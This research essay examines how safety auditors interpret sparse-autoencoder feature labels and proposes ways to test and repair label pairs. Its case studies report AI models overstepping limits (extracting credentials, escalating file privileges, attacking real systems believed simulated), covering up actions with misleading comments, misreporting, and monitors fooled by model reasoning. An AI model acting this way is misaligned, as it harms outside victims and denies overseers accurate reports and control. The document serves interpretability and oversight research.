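An auditor, who examines a model for dangerous behaviour, starts with text the model has already written and tries to infer what the model was doing from the features that were active as it wrote. People who steer a model work in the opposite order, choosing the features first and then reading what the model writes. Anthropic has published several findings from such audits in its system cards, reports that describe how a developer tested a new model.

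The same two labels can lead an auditor to report a danger that isn't there or to miss one that is. Suppose features labeled "deception" and "fiction" are both active. An auditor who joins the labels with "and" will report deception, which is a false alarm if the model was writing a spy novel. If the model was instead inventing facts to mislead a user, an auditor who reads the labels as "fictional deception" will report nothing and miss the danger.

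### What a label about danger can mean

Templeton and colleagues listed dozens of features in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed relevant to safety. The deception group includes "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others" and "References to entities that are deceived". These labels name topics, but the researchers often use shorter names. They call one feature "treacherous turns", a term in AI safety for an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to. Its longer label is "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". One of the texts that activated the feature most strongly was a complaint about companies that introduce advertisements once they dominate a market.

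Some of these features could produce the behaviour their labels describe. When the researchers clamped a secrecy feature to five times its highest value, Claude planned to lie to the user. This doesn't show that Claude plans to lie whenever the feature is active in ordinary use. The researchers also warn that an active feature for dangerous AI doesn't imply that Claude has malicious goals, since Claude might need the feature to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

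A feature with an alarming label may help prevent harm. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, Claude's reply began "I cannot". The researchers estimated that the feature that contributed most to "cannot" was one for drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports that an early version of the model lacked the credentials to sign some code, so it tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. As one might expect, subtracting this feature made the model less likely to search for credentials, because it stuck to ordinary methods. But adding the feature also made the search less likely, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

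In some other scenarios, adding a moderate amount of such a feature made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both a risky action and its bad connotations. An auditor who sees the label "unsafe and risky code" therefore can't tell from it whether the model is about to take the risky action or refuse.

### "Fake or suspicious content"

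Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well in tests because it recognized them as tests. The researchers chose ten SAE features that might be related to this recognition. Their labels included "Living in a simulation or dream", "Rationalism and AI safety" and "Fake or suspicious content". The only label that mentioned tests was "Lessons or tests from fate or God".

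The researchers chose four of the features because they had become more active on staged scenarios as training progressed. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* mentions that these features responded to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The idea that the model recognized a test was therefore inferred from where the features were active, and was not in any label.

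To test the inference, the researchers gave the model 100 staged opportunities for wrongdoing. Without steering, it never misbehaved, and in over 80% of cases its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test. They then subtracted each of the ten features and each of four other vectors in separate runs. Every subtraction made the remarks less common, and with some of the vectors the model began to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of cases. Subtracting ten random features reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result.

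The "fake or suspicious content" feature stood out in longer simulated scenarios, where subtracting it increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". It normally left the data alone, but used it when the feature was subtracted, even though it wrote that doing so violated the policy.

The "or" in the label allows two explanations. If the feature represents fakeness, subtracting it may make a staged scenario seem real. If it represents suspiciousness, subtracting it may make the model less wary of shady opportunities, whether or not it recognizes a test. Anthropic accepts that its vectors might mix test recognition with something closer to ethics, but considers this less likely because the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about good or bad behaviour. It also points out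 that noticing a test might "simply remind the model of its ethical principles", without strategic deception. Without steering, the features only weakly predicted whether an earlier version of the model would misbehave.

When Anthropic did similar experiments for its Claude Opus 4.5 system card (2025), the effects were weaker. Subtracting features and vectors related to tests modestly increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations, but subtracting random features also increased it, though by less. In two other evaluations, subtracting some of the vectors improved the model's behaviour. The vectors and tests differed somewhat, so the two models aren't strictly comparable, but an auditor can't assume that a label about fakery will have the same significance in the next model.

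### Whose deception?

A label such as "deception" doesn't specify who is deceiving whom. The deceiver could be the model, a character in a story, a user who wants help with a scam, or someone in an article the model is reading.

Opus 4.5 has a feature that Anthropic labels "fraud/deception". Many of the texts that activate it are about scams by people with false identities, and its direction favours "fake", "false" and "disguise". It was also often active when someone asked Claude to play a human character. In one case, the user wanted to practise customer service conversations for call-centre training. Role-play is a kind of fiction, so a "fiction" feature could easily have been active too. Joining the two labels with "and" would then falsely imply that Claude was deceiving somebody, when the user had asked for the performance.

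In another case, the instructions told Claude to write emails as a human and make sure the recipients believed it. The same two labels would fit, and an auditor who took "fiction" to rule out "deception" would miss a real plan to mislead people. But the feature was already active on an earlier, harmless part of the instructions, which asked for "empathetic, professional emails", so it wasn't simply detecting that plan.

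Anthropic offers two explanations for the role-play results. Claude may have been considering whether the role-play was deceptive so that it could refuse if necessary, or it may have represented the role-play itself as deceptive. A third possibility is that the label is too narrow. The feature might respond to taking on an identity that isn't one's own, which both con artists and actors do.

A text can contain more than one deception. In a test of an early version of Opus 4.5, an automated auditor (another model that invents scenarios) gave Claude false news reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude didn't mention the reports and instead gave the user a cheerful summary of interpretability research from memory, presenting it as search results. Features labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were active. "Fake explanations" could describe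 either the auditor's reports or Claude's summary, since both were false.

Two more features helped the researchers explain this. One responded to prompt injections, which are instructions or other material planted in a text to manipulate the model that reads it. The other was labeled "ignoring prompt injections". Anthropic concluded that Claude took the reports for an injection, kept quiet about them because its training encouraged that, and represented its silence as a kind of concealment. The auditor has to supply the causal link that this explanation depends on.

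The researchers checked the explanation by having the model continue the transcript as an outside analyst. In many of the analyses, the analyst identified the reports as an attempt at manipulation, and in 12 of 30 it noted that Claude's answer could count as uncooperative or deceptive. This supports Anthropic's account, though the same model wrote both the answer and the analyses.

Even if the model is clearly the one evading something, a label may not reveal the model's attitude toward the evasion. A safety filter stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then wrote a script that left a place for the user to add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. But a separate tool, which describes activations in sentences, described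 the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a judgment that this was wrong.

### Alleged crimes and former backdoors

The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature labelled "Descriptions of criminal behavior of various kinds". Suppose it also had a feature for "alleged", and both were active while the model summarized a newspaper article. The labels joined with "and" would imply that somebody committed a crime. But the article may be about a false accusation, and the model is only summarizing it either way, so the usual mistake here is to raise a false alarm.

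An auditor can also miss a danger by correctly tracing both labels to an allegation and looking no further. In one staged scenario for Sonnet 4.5, company emails revealed that the AI assistant had been leaking the company's techniques to students. The assistant then had a chance to delete the evidence, and it deleted the files when one of the test-related vectors was subtracted. Features for "crime" and "alleged" could well be active on the emails alone, whatever the model did next.

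Templeton and colleagues found a feature labelled "Discussion of backdoors in code", where a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer system. The feature was also active on pictures of hidden cameras and jewellery with a USB drive inside, so its activity isn't good evidence that the code the model is reading has a backdoor, even before an auditor combines its label with a second one.

Suppose a feature labeled "backdoor" and one labeled "former" are both active. An auditor who joins the labels with "and" would infer that there is a backdoor now, which is a false alarm if a programmer has removed it. But "A former employee left a backdoor in the login code" would also activate both features, and that backdoor may still be open. An auditor who read the labels as "former backdoor" would miss it, because the labels don't show which word "former" modifies.

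A backdoor can matter even after it has been removed. An early version of Mythos Preview needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to put code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, then disable itself. Features for backdoors and malware were active while the model made the plan, and features for "strategic manipulation" were active during the clean-up. In a code comment, the model gave a more innocent reason for the clean-up, which was to keep later comparisons between files tidy. Anthropic calls this reason technically plausible but treats the episode as a cover-up. "Former" would correctly describe the exploit by then, but its removal was part of what should have worried an auditor.

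### A simulated attack on real computers

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, where the participant breaks into a target computer to find a piece of secret information. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Most people would take the labels "attack" and "simulated" together to mean an exercise that harms nobody, which would have been a serious mistake in these incidents.

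In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model's written reasoning referred to a simulation throughout.

Anthropic's assessment contains no findings about SAE features, so we don't know which labels an auditor would have seen. But a model that attacks real computers while describing them as simulated could plausibly activate features for both "attack" and "simulated". Those labels would describe, at most, what the model represents. An auditor couldn't infer from them whether the attack had victims, because that depends on the network, which the people who ran the exercise were wrong about too.

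It is also unclear what "simulated" would apply to. A capture-the-flag exercise normally involves using real commands to break into a real computer set up as a practice target. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a true simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. In about three quarters of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors. The labels "attack" and "simulated" would fit all of these runs.

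We also can't assume that the model would have stopped if it had represented the systems as real. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. When told bluntly that the host was live on the public internet, it did not upload the package as planned, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

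Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company without calling it simulated. It usually recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An auditor who relied on a "simulated" feature to catch this kind of mistake would probably have missed it.

The word "simulation" also misled people and monitoring systems. Anthropic's first report on three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly classed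 evidence this way after only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also tested an automated monitor, a Claude model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous actions. It flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. The reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the actions had no real consequences. An auditor would make the same mistake by dismissing an "attack" label because a "simulated" label appeared with it.

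Evidence from inside the model didn't settle what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short written explanations. For 44 of the 234 actions that explicitly mentioned a simulation, the explanations contained some sign that the environment was real. Other explanations included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". This sounds like self-deception, but Anthropic points out that it may just describe what the model was writing, which was an argument that its situation was simulated. Anthropic regards these results as weak evidence, partly because the tool's explanations can contain fabrications.

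### When two labels are only one piece of evidence

If two safety-relevant features are active, an auditor may feel more confident than if only one were. Whether this is justified depends on how independent the features are. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 transcripts contain real deception, and each of two features is active on half of those and 1% of the others. The table shows how many transcripts the auditor would flag.

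| Active features | Deceptive transcripts | Other transcripts | Share that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 50 | 999 | 5% |
| Both, if they are independent within each group | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| Both, if they are always active together | 50 | 999 | 5% |

Two independent features would make deception likely. Two features that always occur together are no better than one, however different their labels sound.

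Features with similar themes may not be independent enough. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main experiments of Templeton and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available SAEs. They found interpretable features and steered with them, but had difficulty telling thematically similar features apart. Steering results also depended heavily on layer, strength and context. They conclude that current methods often aren't reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

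Ronge and colleagues explain that an SAE has a fixed number of features and nothing limits how similar they can be. Two features can therefore have sensible labels without being clearly distinct. For Sonnet 4.5, the labels "Fantasy / fiction", "Fictional / hypothetical" and "Fictional content and entities" might all fit the same short story, so an auditor shouldn't count them as three separate findings.

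Similar features can be a problem even when an auditor doesn't count them twice. The labels "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others" and "References to entities that are deceived" describe opposite sides of the same event. If the SAE doesn't separate the two features well, the auditor can't tell whether the model is representing a deceiver or a victim.

The stress test used an older, fairly small model, and the features in Anthropic's own SAEs may be easier to tell apart. But outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic hasn't released those SAEs.

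### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers who use labels in audits could reply that they have always treated a label only as a hypothesis about what a feature represents and a guide to where to look. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers recommended in 2024 that people treat automatic labels this way.

To monitor Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The system discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept, or was writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Researchers read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

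In one transcript, the features "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were both active. The model was supposed to do a task in a web browser, but it had opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. Joining the two labels with "and" describes what happened quite well. The researchers knew this because they had read the transcript.

In another episode, the label was "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. Someone who saw only the label would suspect something much worse. Anthropic still considered the episode worth knowing about, because rewarding a model for ignoring a restriction when it represents doing so as morally wrong might teach it to ignore other restrictions.

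Reading the transcript before acting on a label is a good defence against false alarms, but a weaker one against missed dangers. Filtering out fiction removes many spy novels, but it could also remove a case in which the model uses a story as cover. And if no feature is active enough to flag a transcript, nobody may read it. To rule out deception, an auditor needs evidence that the relevant feature is active whenever deception is present. Templeton and colleagues found this kind of claim harder to check than the converse, that a concept is present when its feature is active.

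An auditor may also not think to search for the label that leads to a discovery. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. It can't do this, but it replied that it had. Just before the answer, they noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped this feature to twice its highest value, Claude's answer included the word and an explanation that it couldn't really forget. An auditor who searched only for labels about deception might never have looked at that feature.

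## How can a pair of labels be tested, and repaired if it fails?

An auditor can check whether two labels fit a transcript by reading it. To rely on those labels elsewhere, the auditor needs to know how often they fit when both features are active. Researchers already score single labels in roughly this way, but an auditor can learn little about pairs from those scores.

### How researchers score a single label

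The usual score measures how well a label predicts where its feature is active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly. Another instance of the model then received the label and 100 texts, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't, and predicted which texts activated it. The score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

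Researchers call this detection. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced it along with fuzzing, in which the judging model sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. Both are much cheaper than the original method, in which a model predicts the activation at every token. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

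Random texts make the test too easy. Suppose a feature is active only on handguns and its label is "weapons". Few random texts mention weapons, so the label will score almost perfectly. Sentences about swords and missiles would expose the mistake. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore look for sentences that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature, and they report that these falsify labels more effectively.

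### High scores from random networks

A good average score also doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the copies unable to produce sensible text. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions scored worse in the smallest models.

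As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so two occurrences of "gun" had nothing in common. The scores fell almost to chance, which suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a label that mentions the word will predict the feature's activity.

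For example, one feature from a network with random weights but trained word vectors got a label that began "Adjectives describing size". In all three of its top texts, the active token was "small". The label suggests an abstract concept, but the feature may only detect that one word. Features from the random networks generally responded to fewer different tokens than features from the trained networks, especially in later layers, but the average scores didn't reflect this.

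Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The labels of these features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

This baseline is not fully random, because its features could still have learned a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start. That is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter version used fixed random weights to determine when each feature is active, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

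Heap and colleagues conclude that high aggregate scores alone don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered learned features that matter to the model's computation. They don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

### Why two good scores don't certify a pair

Suppose a firearms feature is active in 10,000 texts, and an inauthenticity feature is also active in 100 of them. A detection test that samples 50 of the 10,000 will include an average of 0.5 texts in which both are active. Even if the firearms label were wrong about every such text, its expected score would fall by only half a point out of 100.

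The score also favours topic labels. If a feature is active on both real and fake guns, the label "references to guns" predicts its activity well, while "a real gun is present" misses all the fake ones. The first label's higher score is justified, but it isn't evidence that the label can be read as a predicate.

Different features can also have the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. The most common labels were mostly about singular and plural words, so a random sample of features would probably contain fewer duplicate labels. But shared labels affect any test of pairs, because a result for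 one firearms feature may not hold for another with the same label.

McCann proposes testing a label on two texts at a time, one that activates only the label's own feature and one that activates only a similar feature. A label that fits both features equally well will score about 0.5, even if its detection score is high. McCann estimates that this test would cost about 32 times as much as detection scoring.

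### A procedure for pairs

The procedure below is a proposal that combines published methods. No one has validated it as a whole.

The test starts with about 200 texts in which both features are active on the same token, sampled across the whole range of activation strengths because labels fit weak activations less well. How much text this requires depends on how common the features are. If they are independent and active on 1.72% and 1% of tokens, both will be active on about 172 tokens in every million, so a little over a million tokens is enough. If each is active on only one token in 10,000, finding 200 cases could take 20 billion tokens, and it may be more practical to have a language model write suitable texts.

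People or a language model then judge each text by answering four questions:

- Does A's label fit the text?
- Does B's label fit the text?
- Do both labels describe the same thing?
- Does that thing really have both properties?

The judges should be able to answer "can't tell" to the last question, for cases such as an alleged thief. They should also see some texts in which only one of the features is active, without being told which ones. Judges who say that both labels fit these texts as often as they fit the others are probably too generous.

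The next step is to compare phrases that differ in one word, such as "real gun", "fake gun" and "yellow gun", in the same sentence. If the firearms feature is equally active on all three, its activity doesn't indicate whether the gun is real. "Yellow gun" is a control for the effect of adding any adjective. The comparison should cover many sentences and several words for fakes.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a model for this step in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They tested features that seemed to represent reasoning by inserting tokens into texts and having a language model search for counterexamples. A later version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suggests that such features may respond to simpler things that often accompany reasoning. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent fake guns could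 be responding to the word "toy".

Finally, steer the model with neither feature, with each one alone and with both, and measure something that depends on whether the gun is real. For example, suppose we ask for 100 stories under each condition and count those in which someone fires the gun:

| Steering with | Stories in which the gun fires |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 |
| Firearms | 50 |
| Inauthenticity | 6 |
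| Both | 20 |

If the effects were additive, we would expect 52 stories with both features. The interaction is

$$20 - 50 - 6 + 4 = -32$$

We would expect a negative sign if the inauthenticity feature made the guns fake. The additivity residual would not show this sign. But the number of shots could also fall because steering with two features damages the stories. To check this, the tester could replace the inauthenticity feature with random directions of the same length and repeat the test at several strengths, as in the steering grids of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen. Someone also has to read the stories to check that the guns are fake, since a real gun may also go unfired.

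### A pair that passes one reading and fails the other

Suppose that we judge 200 texts for the labels "references to firearms or guns" and "terms associated with inauthenticity or deception". The counts are invented:

| What the judges find | Texts |
|---|---|
| At least one label doesn't fit the text | 24 |
| Both fit, but they describe different things, such as a revolver and a forged passport | 66 |
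| Both describe one thing, and it isn't a firearm | 80 |
| Both describe one thing, and the text leaves open whether it is a firearm | 8 |
| Both describe one thing, and it is a firearm, such as a working copy of a famous pistol | 22 |

The topic reading is true of all but the 24 texts in the top row, so it passes in 176 of 200 cases (88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 92%). The predicate reading is clearly true of only the 22 texts in the bottom row (11%, with an interval of about 7% to 16%).

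Testing each label separately could have predicted the 88%. Suppose that the firearms label fits 94% of these texts and the inauthenticity label fits 92%. If their errors were independent, both would fit about 86% of them. But separate tests could not have predicted the 11%, because it depends on how the texts relate firearms to inauthenticity.

Testers should decide what counts as a pass before running the test. A researcher who sorts documents by subject might accept 80% on the topic reading. An auditor who wants to report that a model planned to use a real weapon needs the predicate reading, and 11% is far too low for that.

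Testing one pair on 200 texts, with four questions per text, requires up to 800 judgments. Testing all 44,850 pairs among 300 active features could take nearly 36 million judgments, so testers would have to choose pairs that matter for a particular decision.

The table also shows what kind of repair would help. Better labels might fix many of the 24 texts in the top row. Fixing the 66 texts about different things would require information about binding, and fixing the 80 texts about things that aren't firearms would require some way to represent what "fake" does to "gun".

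### Repairing the labels

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi replace the usual short phrase with a structured label that can have a separate component for each of a feature's meanings. Their program searches through a tree of possible labels and revises them repeatedly. They report that both the format and the search improved the labels. Revising a label repeatedly requires more computation from the labelling model than writing it once, and finding close counterexamples requires further computation.

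*Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes another structured format, whose building blocks include exact tokens and grammatical variants of words. Such a format could show that GPT-2's "Gun" feature responds to a string of letters, not just to weapons.

Structured labels could reduce the number of texts in the top row of the table. If the close counterexamples included both real and fake guns, they might also show that the firearms feature covers replicas. The label could then be revised to "references to guns, including imitations", which would make a reader less likely to infer a real gun. But the label of the inauthenticity feature still wouldn't indicate what that feature does to guns, watches or senators.

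One workaround is to write a label for the pair from texts in which both features are active. For the 200 texts above, it might be "imitation guns, or real guns in stories about fraud". This label would be accurate, and the "or" would show readers that the two features don't determine which case applies. However, every pair that someone wants to use would need its own label.

### Labels from a feature's effects

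Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, 2025) write labels based on how a feature affects the model's output. One method finds the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes or suppresses, which takes a single matrix multiplication. Another amplifies the feature on 32 short, random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

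In one test of the labels, a model was steered with three features separately, and a judging model had to pick the set of texts that matched one feature's label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Output-based labels generally did better on this test than ordinary labels, while ordinary labels did better at predicting what activates a feature. Combining both sources of information usually worked best on both tests. In Gemma-2, the combined labels improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%.

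One feature shows why both kinds of label can be necessary. It was active on text about competition in business and finance, but it promoted words related to war. Together, these facts suggest "trade war" or "bidding war". A trade war isn't a war, much as a stone lion isn't a lion. A reader who joined "business competition" and "war" with "and" might instead imagine companies profiting from an armed conflict.

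The researchers compared the ordinary and output-based labels of 100 features by hand. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For another 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the ordinary one. For the remaining 23, the labels described different aspects of the feature, so a reader had to combine them to understand even a single feature.

Output-based labels take little compute to produce, but they work poorly for "fake". The tokens that the inauthenticity feature promotes, such as "faux", don't explain why a fake gun can't shoot but a fake Rolex can tell the time. Averaging over random prompts makes this worse, because it mixes the feature's effect on guns with its effect on everything else. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* makes the related point that a feature can contribute coherently to a model's behaviour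 without always promoting the same tokens.

It might work better to amplify the inauthenticity feature only on prompts about guns, then only on prompts about watches, and write a separate label for each. If the results differed in the right way, the labels would describe how "fake" modifies each noun. But someone would have to choose the nouns in advance.

### Training features with one meaning each

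Some features need repair because they combine several meanings. Like Leask and colleagues, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses a second SAE to split feature directions into shared parts, but trains this smaller SAE alongside the main one. If the small SAE rebuilds a direction well, the main SAE pays a penalty for that feature:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

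Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the small SAE's reconstruction of the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. A perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1, and a very poor one gives almost 0. The main SAE therefore learns directions that are harder to build from shared parts.

In GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between features' activity by 7.5%. The average fuzzing score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where guessing scores 0. But the SAE's reconstruction error also rose, by 9.3%. Running the language model on the reconstructions increased its prediction error by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE.

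The method separated some mixed meanings. A single feature for "too" became one for "too hot" and another for "me too", and in Gemma 2 9B a feature for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers. But the new features weren't always easier to label. The original "too" feature had a fuzzing score of 0.727, while its two replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174. Of the features Levinson matched between the two SAEs, only 51.6% scored higher with the new method.

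Even with cleaner "gun" and "fake" features, the reader would still have to work out how one affects the other. The penalty could even remove useful information, because it would discourage a feature for fake guns whose direction was close to a sum of parts for guns and fakery. It would be less likely to discourage that feature if the model represented fake guns with a new direction that the small SAE couldn't rebuild. The method is also a poor remedy for absorption if the general feature that stays off already has only one meaning.

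### Adding a term for each pair

The most direct repair changes how an SAE combines features. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but let the decoder add a direction for each pair of active features. Leaving out a similar term for groups of three, and absorbing a constant into the pair directions, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\,\mathbf{d}_{ij}$$

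The product $f_i f_j$ is zero unless both features are active. This is enough to solve the earlier problem with three properties, where a gun was $(1,1,0)$ because it is gun-shaped and fires, and a watch was $(0,0,1)$ because it tells the time. Let the "fake" feature contribute nothing alone, and give the pair "fake" and "gun" the direction $(0,-1,0)$. With every active feature at strength 1, the results are

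$$\text{fake gun} = (1,1,0) + (0,0,0) + (0,-1,0) = (1,0,0)$$

$$\text{fake watch} = (0,0,1) + (0,0,0) + (0,0,0) = (0,0,1)$$

The fake gun no longer fires, while the copied Rolex still tells the time.

An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to store a separate direction for each. Koromilas and colleagues instead give each feature a short list of numbers, $\mathbf{u}_i$, and compute the pair's direction from the two lists:

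$$\mathbf{d}_{ij} = C\,(\mathbf{u}_i \odot \mathbf{u}_j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry, and $C$ is a matrix that all the pairs share. For GPT-2 small, each list has 64 numbers, and the SAE has only about 3% more parameters than before.

The researchers tested how well the single best feature could identify properties such as a text's language, subject or sentiment. Across four models and three types of SAE, the score rose by an average of about 8 points out of 100, with similar reconstruction error. The gain was about 3 points in the largest model, Gemma-2-2B, and nearly 12 in GPT-2 small. The test shows that individual features became better at tracking topics, but not that the pair terms represent meanings correctly.

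The size of the pair terms had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the features occurred together, so the terms don't just reflect which topics often appear together. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs for how well the interaction matched the concept that the two features suggest together, and 12% scored above 0.9. One example combines features for "star" and "coffee" in a text about Starbucks. This is closer to "red herring" than to "fake gun", since you couldn't work out what Starbucks is just from knowing what stars and coffee are.

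The steering results for PolySAE are encouraging, but they don't test what the pair terms do. Adding PolySAE's features for "canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 name the Keystone XL pipeline, while the same test with an ordinary SAE produced a different pipeline. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 such combinations. But the researchers steered with the plain sum $\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{d}_j$ and left out the pair's own direction, so the results suggest only that training with pair terms improves the individual directions.

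None of PolySAE's published examples involves "fake", "former" or "alleged", so we don't know whether it would learn the right direction for "fake gun". Even if it did, $\mathbf{u}_i \odot \mathbf{u}_j$ is the same in either order, and order doesn't affect the term for three features either, so "former fake senator" and "fake former senator" would get the same reconstruction if they activated the same three features equally. Like a matrix for "fake", the pair term also treats all fake watches alike unless another feature distinguishes them.

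PolySAE would also give readers more to label. The SAEs in these experiments had 64 features active at each token, which form 2,016 pairs. A reader who looked only at the labels for "gun" and "fake" would still miss that the gun doesn't fire, because that information would be in the pair's direction.
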